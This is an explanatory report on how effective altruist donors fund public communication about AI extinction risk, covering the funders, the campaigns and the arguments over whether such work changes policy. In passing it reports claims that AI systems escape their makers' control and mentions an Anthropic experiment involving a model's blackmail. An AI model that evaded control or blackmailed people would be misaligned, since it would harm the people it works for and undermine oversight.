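# Effective altruist funding of public communication about AI existential risk: how projects are chosen and whether they change policy

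## Who pays for public communication about AI risk, and what they buy

Public communication about AI existential risk tells people outside the AI safety field that advanced artificial intelligence might cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It includes YouTube videos, news reporting, advertisements, books, documentaries and petitions. Experts disagree about the danger. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. More than 700 researchers and public figures signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the campaign website *Do not accept*. Most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's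 *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

Much of the money for public communication about AI risk comes from donors linked to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, reports that a group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, but concern about AI in these circles is older. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, and the institute switched to working on the dangers in 2005. Campos and Schiff describe the movement that followed as elite-led and technical, unlike the climate and animal welfare movements, which presented their causes early on as social problems.

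A project's theory of change is the stated series of steps that are supposed to lead from its activities to its goal. For a video about AI risk, the steps might be that people watch it, change their beliefs, and put pressure on legislators, who then pass a law. A project's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. A video that reaches a million people can have little counterfactual impact if they would have learned the same thing from the news that month.

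Awareness, in this field, means that a person connects AI with human extinction, ideally without a prompt. Salience is how important an issue is to a person compared with other issues. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) says that most Americans, Europeans and Australians, by a wide margin, already consider the pace of AI progress dangerous, but that the matter is not yet extremely important to them. This opinion does not by itself show awareness in this sense, since people can want slower progress because they fear for their jobs. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

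US tax law also affects what a donor can buy. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, but the law limits how much it can lobby. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. Either kind can run an advertisement about the dangers of AI in general, but one that urges viewers to support a particular bill counts as lobbying.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field. It was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

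The best overview of most of the other funders is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers and donors that consists largely of estimates from public information. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, reports its own total of $34.92 million for 2025 in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). About 86 percent of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, makes grants and also runs its own campaigns. Its largest recent spending on publicity was an $8 million US advertising campaign, according to Combs's *'Protect what's human'* (2026).

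| Funder | Where the money comes from | Latest totals | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors whom it advises | Over $60 million in 2025; about $350 million expected in 2026 | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Its own funds; it also invests for profit | About $30 million in 2025; $100 million planned for 2026 | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
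| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $34.92 million in 2025, all causes; $20–40 million planned for 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Manifund | Donors who give through its open platform | About $6 million in 2025 and the same expected in 2026 | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Donations, including from the public | About $3 million a year | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
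| Future of Life Institute | Chiefly a 2021 cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | $8 million for one campaign in 2026 (not a yearly total) | Combs |

Adding up the rows does not give a reliable total, because some money appears twice where one funder gives through another. Longview's figure for 2026 is especially rough. The *AI safety funder bulletin* calculates it by doubling the increase in the total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million to $266 million between the new year and June.

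Nearly all of these totals cover AI safety as a whole, and public communication is only part of that. The four large grants that Coefficient Giving highlighted in its announcement all went to research and data. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and more than $70 million for the laboratory Redwood Research. A communication project with a budget of a few million dollars is therefore large for its kind, but would be a small share of its biggest potential donor's spending.

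Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient's staff would recommend, and some conservative groups in AI policy may not suit it, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). A policy group's standing depends partly on who funds it, so a right-of-center group benefits from donors its audience recognizes as right-of-center. Many grantees also want less than half of their budget to come from any one source, so each dollar they raise elsewhere can let them accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. The funding base has begun to widen. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, reported that it directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

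Much of the new money has ties to the companies whose products the campaigns warn about. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and political groups with industry backing accuse the safety movement of promoting regulation that favors that company. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links a further $40 billion a year to two stock market listings. Manifund's founder has asked what happens if the shares collapse. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz hold much of their wealth in AI. One of the people he consulted thought the chance of an 80 percent fall in the leading laboratories' value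 within two years was, if anything, above 10 percent. Another replied that safety funding would matter much less if that happened.

Donors outside EA also fund work on AI. Humanity AI, a coalition of US foundations that includes the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, has pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI and society, most of which has little to do with extinction risk. The line between EA and other donors is not sharp. The co-founders of the Pro-Human AI Coalition include Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded FLI, and Frank McCourt, who founded the technology nonprofit Project Liberty. The coalition has more than 50 member organizations, and its work includes campaign messaging.

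### What the money buys

Funders pay for video in several ways, from grants to established channels to payments for a single episode. Between December 2021 and May 2023, Open Philanthropy made three grants, of $2.6 million, $3 million and $1.7 million, to Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel that makes animated films about science. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — AI Safety Communications Centre* lists the grants under titles such as "Short-form Video Content", with no mention of AI, so they show a funder's early interest in mass video, not what a message about extinction costs. FLI's program for digital creators, which is more closely related to AI risk, had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

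ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays creators who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 together drew just over 8,000. An episode it sponsored on the popular channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. If the goal is views, these figures make a strong case for paying established creators instead of building an audience, but view counts don't show what viewers thought afterwards. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley takes a related approach and trains creators. It supported about a dozen of them for eight weeks, on condition that 60 percent of their output in that time dealt with AI's effects on society.

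Funders who support journalism leave the content to reporters and editors. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, has pledged $10 million by the end of 2027 for coverage of AI, including grants to newsrooms, according to Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026). Helping reporters find experts is a much cheaper way to influence coverage. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $288,000 for the AI Safety Communications Centre, which connected journalists with AI safety specialists and gave the specialists communications support.

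Advertising gives the sponsor full control of the words. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched its $8 million campaign, "Protect What's Human", in February 2026, with an initial six- to seven-figure sum for each of five states: Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Several of them were considering AI laws, according to FLI's *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026). The messages FLI quoted concern children, jobs, privacy and healthcare. On a much smaller scale, the makers of the podcast *For Humanity* sought money on Manifund for Google and YouTube advertisements, aiming for more than 100,000 new subscribers. They reported that some of their short videos, which covered unrelated topics but included a message about AI risk, turned 20 to 30 percent of viewers into subscribers.

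Books and films take more of the audience's time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It became a bestseller, and a member of Congress held up a copy in the chamber the following January, according to Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), writing under the same title. For the anniversary they gave away 1,000 electronic copies. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI existential risk, had 5.8 million views by April 2026. The cost to donors of either work is hard to work out because readers and cinemagoers pay part of it.

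Grassroots groups recruit volunteers who protest, write to politicians and talk to their neighbors. The best known is PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI systems and has separately led global and US organizations. The funders most open to small or new applicants make modest grants. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000.

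### From a handful of projects to mass campaigns

In 2021, a donor who wanted to pay for public communication about extinction from AI had almost nothing to fund. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that began that year, was one of the few organizations whose main audience was the general public. Wealthy donors had instead spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions and training people to work in them. This changed after chatbots brought AI into daily life. By October 2025, Coefficient Giving observed that progress in AI had increased the political appetite for advocacy and communications and had led to many promising initiatives. A year later, the projects had audiences in the hundreds of millions.

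In early October 2026, the Center for AI Safety (2026) launched three initiatives to mobilize online creators, the music industry and others. *AISN #83*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), described Team Human, a campaign from that month, as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. According to Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the campaign is led by creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined. They include the engineer Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, a channel that Open Philanthropy had supported years earlier. Visitors to the website sign a short call for a global slowdown, and the Center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The website warns that AI could be the last thing that happens to humanity, and also raises concerns about scams, deepfakes and artists who must compete with copies of themselves.

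MIRI's November 2026 campaign, "Do Not Accept", focuses much more on extinction. MIRI made it with the agency Don't Panic, and the website imitates the terms and conditions that people accept without reading. Visitors read that they have agreed to AI systems that already escape their makers' control, to companies that break their safety commitments, and to a technology that "will very likely kill everyone". They can then sign a refusal. MIRI also planned to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to buy outdoor advertising in New York.

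The first reactions came from people who share MIRI's concern, and they were mixed. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, objected that the campaign never defines superintelligence, which viewers might confuse with President Trump's use of "super intelligence" for AI in general. More fundamentally, rcc complained that the film makes people feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, without giving them a reason to think AI would cause it. Caleb Biddulph replied that many people respond better when the emotional appeal comes before the argument, and that films such as *The Terminator* have already made the idea familiar. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because its absence suggests that few people care. None of the three cited a test of the film on viewers.

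### Where funders part

Grantmakers have the same disagreements, with more money at stake. They differ on whether to address the public or concentrate on the few officials, researchers and executives who can act directly. Those who favor the public then have to decide how much to say about extinction. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, told the Berkeley fellows that a failed video about an Anthropic experiment reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the company's paper. Funders will disagree about whether to encourage this approach, depending on whether they care more about attention or credibility.

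Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the large sums going to opposing camps have polarized the field and undermined policy responses to existing harms. Donors who reject that criticism must still choose between projects that report results as views, subscribers and signatures, although the grants are meant to change what people believe and what governments do.

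## The case for informing the general public

The Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam set out the case for informing the public at a time when hardly anyone was trying to do so. Otto Barten, a physicist and energy engineer who had sold a start-up in smart charging for electric vehicles, founded it in May 2021 and introduced it to effective altruists that August. It had no outside funding. In that introduction, the Existential Risk Observatory gave its aim as reducing the risk of human extinction by informing the public debate. Its argument has four premises:

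- Most people have never heard of existential risk or of its main sources.
- If more people knew, the field would gain talent, funding, institutes, political priority and a wider range of people, which would make its responses more robust.
- No other organization specializes in telling the public.
- Careful communication does little harm.

If all four hold, the case for a small donation is very good. The work is cheap, almost nobody else does it, and a single new research program or government budget line could repay the cost many times over. Private persuasion may also not be enough, because an official who already worries about extinction will find it hard to spend money on a danger that voters have never heard of. In a November 2024 appeal to donors, Barten asked, "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" He blamed low awareness for the failure of regulation such as SB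 1047, a California bill on AI safety. The bill is an awkward example, because the legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it.

### What the Observatory did

The Observatory chose newspapers over social media because it thought newspaper articles leave room for a careful message and lend it credibility, while social media posts may have to be sensational to get noticed. Its first measure of success was the number of articles in major Dutch news outlets that mentioned existential risk, which it aimed to raise by at least 25 percent by the end of March 2022.

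In January 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory reported that it had met the target early. Dutch national print media had published seven articles about existential risk and AI in 2021 without its help. The Observatory added two opinion pieces, one in *De Telegraaf*, the country's largest newspaper, and one in the Amsterdam paper *Het Parool*, for an increase of 29 percent. With a base of seven, it needed exactly two articles to meet the target. The result shows that a new group without a reputation can get its argument into a national newspaper, and these two pieces would almost certainly not have appeared otherwise. But the measure counts the Observatory's own articles, so a donor can't use it to judge what readers took from them.

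The Observatory used other people's figures to estimate the effect on readers. The two newspapers claimed about 1.2 million readers, or roughly 12 percent of Dutch people between 20 and 65. The Observatory cited research in which 15 to 20 percent of readers changed their opinion after reading an opinion piece, and about half of those changes lasted. Multiplying these figures gives 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of mind, but only if everyone who saw either newspaper read the article, so the true number must be much lower. The Observatory later ran its own studies of readers' responses.

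The Observatory reported later in 2022 that a leading columnist had written about existential risk from AI, and that another journalist was planning a major article and proposing a public debate. This is more telling than the 29 percent. If the early opinion pieces helped cause it, they had an effect beyond their own readers. The Observatory concluded that information spreads mostly through social contact, first to journalists and other leaders of the debate, who then inform everyone else. In practice, it spent much of its effort on a few dozen influential people, though its mission was to inform the general public. One of its more successful events was an evening of drinks for journalists, effective altruists and public thinkers.

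By November 2024 the Observatory had published four pieces in *TIME* and around 20 other media items in two years. It had held four debates, some timed to precede international AI safety summits, that brought AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell together with journalists and members of parliament. It had also begun policy research on a proposed treaty. Barten told donors that about $35,000 would buy roughly two pieces in leading media and ten supporting ones, $20,000 would pay for an event, and $18,000 for a policy paper.

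The institute still had little money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to support it in 2022, and *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, lists a grant of $24,484 for its events, made in December 2023. Barten described all his past grants as relatively modest, and in November 2024 he had enough money for about five months. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed, and a new Transformative AI Fund replaces it, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

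### How the premises have aged

In 2021 the Observatory offered no measurement of public awareness, so its first premise was a sensible guess. In December 2022 it asked Americans to list three likely causes of human extinction, and only 7 percent named AI. By the autumn of 2026 the share was 34 percent, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. This measure counts people as unaware if they have heard of the danger but rank three others above it, so the share who have heard of it is probably higher.

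In September 2026, an online panic broke out when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, prompted the panic. The surprise of so many people suggests that the premise held for most of the five years, though it probably has less force now that they know. Organizations that take part in AI policy may lag behind the public. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a UN dialogue used the word "takeover", and that less than 1 percent explicitly mentioned existential risks.

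Most of the benefits the Observatory predicted have arrived. The field has far more money and more organizations than in 2021, and politicians discuss extinction in public. It is much harder to show that public awareness produced these gains, because the chatbots that made the public more aware of AI also drew researchers, donors and politicians to the subject directly. The prediction is weakest on funding, since much of the money still comes from a few wealthy people who supported the field before most of the public had heard of it. It is more plausible that public awareness brought in talent, because people have to know a field exists before they can choose a career in it.

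Public campaigning has a clearer connection with diversity. PauseAI UK held a march with several other groups, including Pull the Plug, a new group focused on AI's existing harms. The two groups turned out in equal numbers, although people working on existing harms and those working on extinction have a history of opposing each other. One march is limited evidence, but it brought together the kind of alliance the Observatory had hoped for.

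The premise that nobody else supplies public communication has held up worst. In 2021 almost no organizations supplied it, though individuals had already written books and articles for a general audience. By 2026 a donor could choose among many campaigns, including Team Human and PauseAI. The founder of the French Center for AI Safety wrote in a comment on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* that the center had advised or given interviews to nine French YouTubers, and that one of the resulting videos drew more than 3.5 million views in a month.

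Some donors still consider the work neglected. On *Evitable*, the Manifund page for a newer nonprofit of that name, Josh Thorsteinson explained a donation he made after about two hours of research. He thought that building awareness among mainstream Americans was neglected and probably the best way to get an international halt to frontier AI development. He added that a new group benefits from having many individual donors, because they don't restrict what it can say and their support shows that people care. US AI safety also has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*, though that ratio doesn't show how many advocates would be enough. A donor in 2026 has to ask which country, language or audience the existing campaigns miss. The Observatory was already asking this in early 2022, when it rated six countries by how much they needed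 the work and by its own capacity to do it there, and chose to work in the US as well as the Netherlands.

The Observatory had itself named the main worries about harm: panic, depression, passivity, politicization and the crowding out of other important topics. It answered that outlets such as *The Guardian* and *The Economist* had already covered existential risk, and that reactions on social media showed no significant sign of these effects. It also promised to follow the style of established institutes and to leave out technical details that someone could misuse. This is a fair defense of a few more newspaper articles, but it is in tension with the claim of neglect, because earlier coverage too slight to inform the public would also be too slight to show what happens when most of the public is alarmed.

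After the events of 2026, a funder can no longer rely on the absence of bad reactions to a few articles in 2021. Axios used the word "panic" for the September episode, and there has been violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that one attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning the public before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. Members of the public who dislike AI celebrated the attack, while people in AI safety condemned it. A single attack is not enough to show that public warnings lead to violence, and the argument is as much a criticism of how campaigners warned the public as of their decision to do so.

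### From awareness to salience

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers in fields such as AI safety, gave a newer version of the case on November 25, 2026. He argues that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully, but that the issue lacks salience and governments don't know how people feel. The Observatory had touched on salience in 2021, when it hoped to raise the priority of existential risk even among people who already knew of it, but salience is central to Wiblin's argument.

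His argument depends on the claim that, if it were the US government's top priority, it could stop the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with little difficulty. Only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. A treaty with China would be easier to reach if China also saw the danger. If it did not, the US could use technical briefings, concessions, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage. Politicians would act because they fear public opinion, especially being blamed for a disaster they had been clearly warned about.

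The physical part of this argument is stronger, because advanced chips and data centers are much easier to find than most things governments try to control. The political part is very demanding. Wiblin thinks AI risk must become the country's first priority, or perhaps its second or third, so it would have to compete with matters such as prices, jobs and war. People who say in a poll that they want more careful development also may not accept a policy that would reduce the country's economic growth or military advantage. Wiblin expects opinion to keep moving, because it is flexible and already changing quickly, and because future AI incidents will probably cause sudden jumps in concern.

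If Wiblin is right, funders should change what they pay for. He wrote for individuals, and most of his suggestions require only time: talking frankly to friends and colleagues, posting one's views online, and contacting elected representatives. A video that mainly introduces people to an idea is worth less when most of them already agree with its conclusion. Funders would instead pay for repeated contact with the same people, messengers they already trust, and simple ways to act. They would also measure success by where the risk ranks among the issues that decide people's votes, rather than by whether people have heard of it.

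Communication projects can also make existing public opinion more visible, which doesn't require changing anyone's mind. Wiblin says that someone is paying for bot farms on X (formerly Twitter) that make opposition to AI regulation look more popular than it is. He doesn't know who is behind them, but he thinks they probably mislead the journalists, officials and AI staff who spend much of their time on the site. He suggests that ordinary people respond by repeatedly stating their real views. Donors could also fund opinion polls in particular legislators' districts or tools for contacting those legislators.

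A public campaign may add little if accidents will make people care anyway. In the comments on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, one commenter argued that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident led to mass protests in Germany partly because the country had a strong environmental movement, while the same accident led to almost nothing in other countries. On this view, a donor should pay to keep an organization ready for when people start to care. Another commenter, who had been involved in German protests over internet freedom and a railway station, remembered large protests that began without months of small ones. The first replied that southern Germany already had a long history of environmental protest. Neither offered data, but their disagreement matters for funding because an organization that waits for an incident will look unproductive for years.

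### ControlAI and PauseAI

Miotti, Amadori and Alfour of ControlAI, the British nonprofit that pays established video creators, argue in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that lack of awareness is still the main obstacle to an international ban on superintelligence. They write that officials who negotiate on security rarely take bold positions alone, and respond to pressure from colleagues, legislators, the press, their families and voters. In the paper's account, a ban would require a country to give up economic and military advantages, so these officials will support one only if the pressure comes from many directions, and will ignore demands from a small faction.

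Miotti and colleagues also insist that people must be aware of the risk of extinction in particular. They think a vague dislike of AI is not enough and is sometimes harmful, because it leads to half-measures that do not affect the development of superintelligence. They point to the environmental movement, which made its cause very prominent and then, as they see it, opposed nuclear power and other measures that would have helped. They differ somewhat from Wiblin, who cites majorities that want slower and more careful development. ControlAI would not count that opinion as progress unless people held it because they feared extinction. ControlAI ran a campaign against deepfakes in its first year, but has worked only on extinction since the end of 2024.

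Their evidence comes mainly from more than 300 meetings with lawmakers. They report that most had never had anyone explain the risk to them, and that a single honest conversation is often enough to win support. Lawmakers who agree to such a meeting may be more open to the message than those who decline, so others could be harder to persuade. ControlAI (2026) describes the same "awareness gap" and wants governments to treat superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war. Miotti and colleagues blame the gap on experts who worry in private and soften their words in public.

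ControlAI's plans show what it would cost to build this kind of awareness. Miotti and colleagues use a common marketing rule of thumb, assuming that a person must see each message at least seven to ten times to remember it. With a total budget of $50 million a year, they would spend $16 million on advertising space and expect about 2 billion views in the US. That would be seven or eight views per US adult, or only three on their most cautious figures. Even the higher number is barely enough for one message, and they have several. They would therefore concentrate on part of the population, since even the cautious figures would allow them to reach a tenth of adults about 30 times each. They also hope to have 2 million supporters within a year. About 2 percent of supporters now act on a typical email. At that rate, 2 million supporters would send lawmakers 40,000 messages or calls each time.

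They put the chance of a ban at about 10 percent with $50 million a year and about 30 percent with $500 million, and admit that these numbers come mostly from gut feeling. They are optimistic partly because almost nobody wants to die, so they expect less resistance than campaigns on abortion or marijuana face. But opponents of regulation argue that the danger is exaggerated or that a rival country will win, and people who don't want to die can believe either. If Wiblin is right about the bot farms, someone already thinks resistance is worth paying for.

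PauseAI places more weight on collective action. Its *Theory of Change* presents protests as a way to raise awareness, recruit members and build community, and notes that even small ones can get very good coverage while the subject is new. Its volunteers also lobby politicians by writing to them, meeting them and staying in touch. PauseAI UK says it exists to turn "loose public concern into a focused political force" and to keep up the pressure long enough to matter. It thinks only deep, broad public support can overcome industry lobbying. Like Wiblin, it assumes the concern already exists and needs an outlet.

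Critics worry that small protests make the cause look fringe. *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* argues that protests could be many people's first contact with the idea of extinction from AI, and that a bad first impression would spoil later attempts to persuade them. An organizer replied that large movements nearly always begin with small protests, and that there was no evidence of a backlash. Attendance in San Francisco had stayed between about 25 and 40, though the group had expanded to other cities.

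A PauseAI volunteer's report on handing out leaflets in busy public places is more useful than either prediction. The volunteer found that between a quarter and a half of passers-by are open to the idea of existential risk or have already heard of it. Most of the others don't disagree, but pay more attention to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. The strongest resistance comes from people who believe that social change is impossible. These are one volunteer's impressions, but they fit the Observatory's original diagnosis less well than Wiblin's, which is that many people are already worried but a sense of powerlessness holds them back.

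### Who should do the informing

A donor who accepts the case must also decide what kind of organization to trust to inform the public. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports reporters instead of writing its own message. The AI company Anthropic set up its own organization, the Anthropic Institute, in March 2026.

| | Existential Risk Observatory | Tarbell Center | Anthropic Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
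| Form | Independent institute | Nonprofit that supports journalists | Part of an AI company |
| Resources | Small grants; about five months of money in November 2024 | $10 million pledged by the end of 2027 | About 30 staff at launch |
| Who chooses the message | Its staff, if an editor agrees to publish | Reporters and editors | Staff under an Anthropic co-founder |
| Inside information | What companies disclose | What reporters can find out | Direct access |

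An independent institute can speak most freely because it has no employer or customer to offend. The Observatory, for example, can write that AI might cause extinction and propose a treaty in the same article. But a group with only a few months of funding must keep its donors happy, which limits its independence when it has few of them. An independent institute also can't see information that the AI companies haven't released, so it can explain the danger but will seldom discover anything new about it.

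Funders who pay for journalism give up control of the message but gain credibility, since readers have more reason to trust a reporter than a campaigner. A grant to a newsroom might lead to an investigation of an AI company, a story about jobs, or an article that dismisses the risk of extinction. Such grants therefore suit a donor who believes that accurate coverage will favor caution in the long run better than one who wants to spread a particular message. Reporters can also obtain documents and interview staff. However, a company that dislikes a story can point to the Tarbell Center's ties to the AI safety movement. The best protection is for newsrooms to disclose the grant and for editors to keep full control of what they publish.

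A company's own institute is attractive mainly because it has inside information. Anthropic said in its announcement that the Institute has access to information that only the builders of the most advanced systems have, and promised to report candidly on what it learns. The Institute combines three of the company's research teams: one tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do, another studies how people use them, and the third tracks their effect on jobs and the economy. It will also start new projects to forecast AI progress and examine how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. An outside institute could not do all of this, because much of the evidence is on Anthropic's own computers.

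The conflict of interest is just as plain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads the Institute, and the company funds it and profits from the technology it studies. Even if the Institute's staff say nothing false, the company can influence which results they publish, when, and with what recommendations. The announcement covers jobs, new threats, the values of AI systems and the possibility that AI will improve itself, but not extinction. Miotti and colleagues report that Anthropic's head of growth said the company constantly softens its communications to seem less over the top. They are hardly neutral, because they campaign against what Anthropic is building, but the remark describes the kind of pressure an in-house institute would face.

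The timing made it harder to judge whether the research was independent. Anthropic expanded its public policy team on the same day and announced its first office in Washington. It had also sued 17 federal agencies and the Executive Office of the President after the government classified it as a supply chain risk, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Clark said he had "no concerns" about funding for the research. A company in that position has strong reasons to consider how judges and ministers will view each publication, whatever its researchers prefer.

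Anthropic's findings will be most valuable when they go against its own interests, for example if it reports a dangerous ability in a model it wants to sell. When they support its commercial or political position, outsiders need a way to check them. Donors have little reason to pay for work the company already funds, but good reason to pay reporters or independent researchers who can test its claims.

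Employees who leave can also bring inside information to the public. Coxon's resignation post, not a company report, set off the alarm of September 2026. Former employees can speak without their employer's approval, though they may have grievances and can rarely publish the underlying evidence. Donors can make it safer for them to speak. Zhang and colleagues record that in October 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund paid $15,000 for four weeks of work on a cryptographic tool that would let anonymous whistleblowers prove their credentials.

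## The case for reaching a few people who can act

Many funders who doubt the value of informing everyone still pay for communication. They think most of its benefit comes from the small part of the audience who go on to work on AI safety or whose jobs already let them do something about the danger. On this view, a film with a million viewers succeeds if it leads twenty able people to change careers, and what everyone else remembers matters much less.

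Coefficient Giving calls this kind of work capacity building, which means bringing talented people into a field and equipping them. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports that the capacity-building team has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Asya Bergal joined Coefficient in 2021 and split the job between technical research grants and capacity building, then moved to capacity building full-time, partly because it seemed several times, perhaps ten times, more valuable. Bergal thinks technical grants look much better now but the field still badly underrates capacity building. Bergal also thinks many of the people research and policy organizations are now hiring could do more good by starting organizations that bring in others.

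The team funds communication too. Coefficient Giving's *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* invites applications for media projects as well as training and events. Bergal's list of wanted projects includes high-quality writing and video for new audiences, and introductory workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving was hiring someone to help people in AI governance get better at strategic communication. The team and groups such as ControlAI disagree mostly about what a project should produce. ControlAI wants millions of people to put pressure on governments, while Bergal's argument depends on how many people take up the work.

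### The multiplier argument

If someone who plans to work on AI safety for 40 years spends one of those years persuading an equally able friend to do the same work for 40 years, the field gets 79 years of work instead of 40. The attempt can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail, because a 2.5 percent chance of gaining 40 years of work is enough to make up for the year spent. In Bergal's version, the persuasion takes only a little time, so success almost doubles the person's lifetime impact.

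The argument rests on assumptions about how valuable the recruiter's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. An exceptional researcher might recruit five people who together achieve less than the researcher would have alone. Recruiting someone who would have entered the field anyway adds nothing, except perhaps a few months of earlier work.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* applies the argument to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. If the courses made each of those people about 10 percent more likely to join, BlueDot added nearly 100 careers to the field, or about 14 for each of its seven staff. But 80,000 Hours uses 10 percent as an illustrative assumption. At 1 percent, BlueDot added about ten careers, not many more than the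 seven its staff could have spent on direct work themselves.

The premise about the recruiter's other options has less evidence. Bergal has no rigorous way to compare capacity building with direct work and relies on intuition, including that of colleagues. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research laboratory Redwood, told Bergal that people who could start such an organization should strongly consider it, but that he didn't know how many could.

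Organizers seem to be scarce. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, but only about 300 as fellows in other kinds of work. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified applications for a job helping to run the program. 80,000 Hours is not neutral, since it does this work and receives money from Bergal's team, but a shortage of applicants is easier to observe than the value of a career.

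### What people in the field say influenced them

Bergal's main evidence that persuasion works is a survey the team ran in 2023. It covered people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to, including staff of AI companies and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to name the four most important influences on their career, without giving them a list, so answers could include a partner or their own curiosity. Of the 329 whose answers Bergal reports, 60 percent named a program or organization the team was funding.

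| Influence | Share who named it | People (of 329) |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| Peter Singer's writing | 4% | 14 |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| Toby Ord's writing | 4% | 12 |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 3% | 9 |

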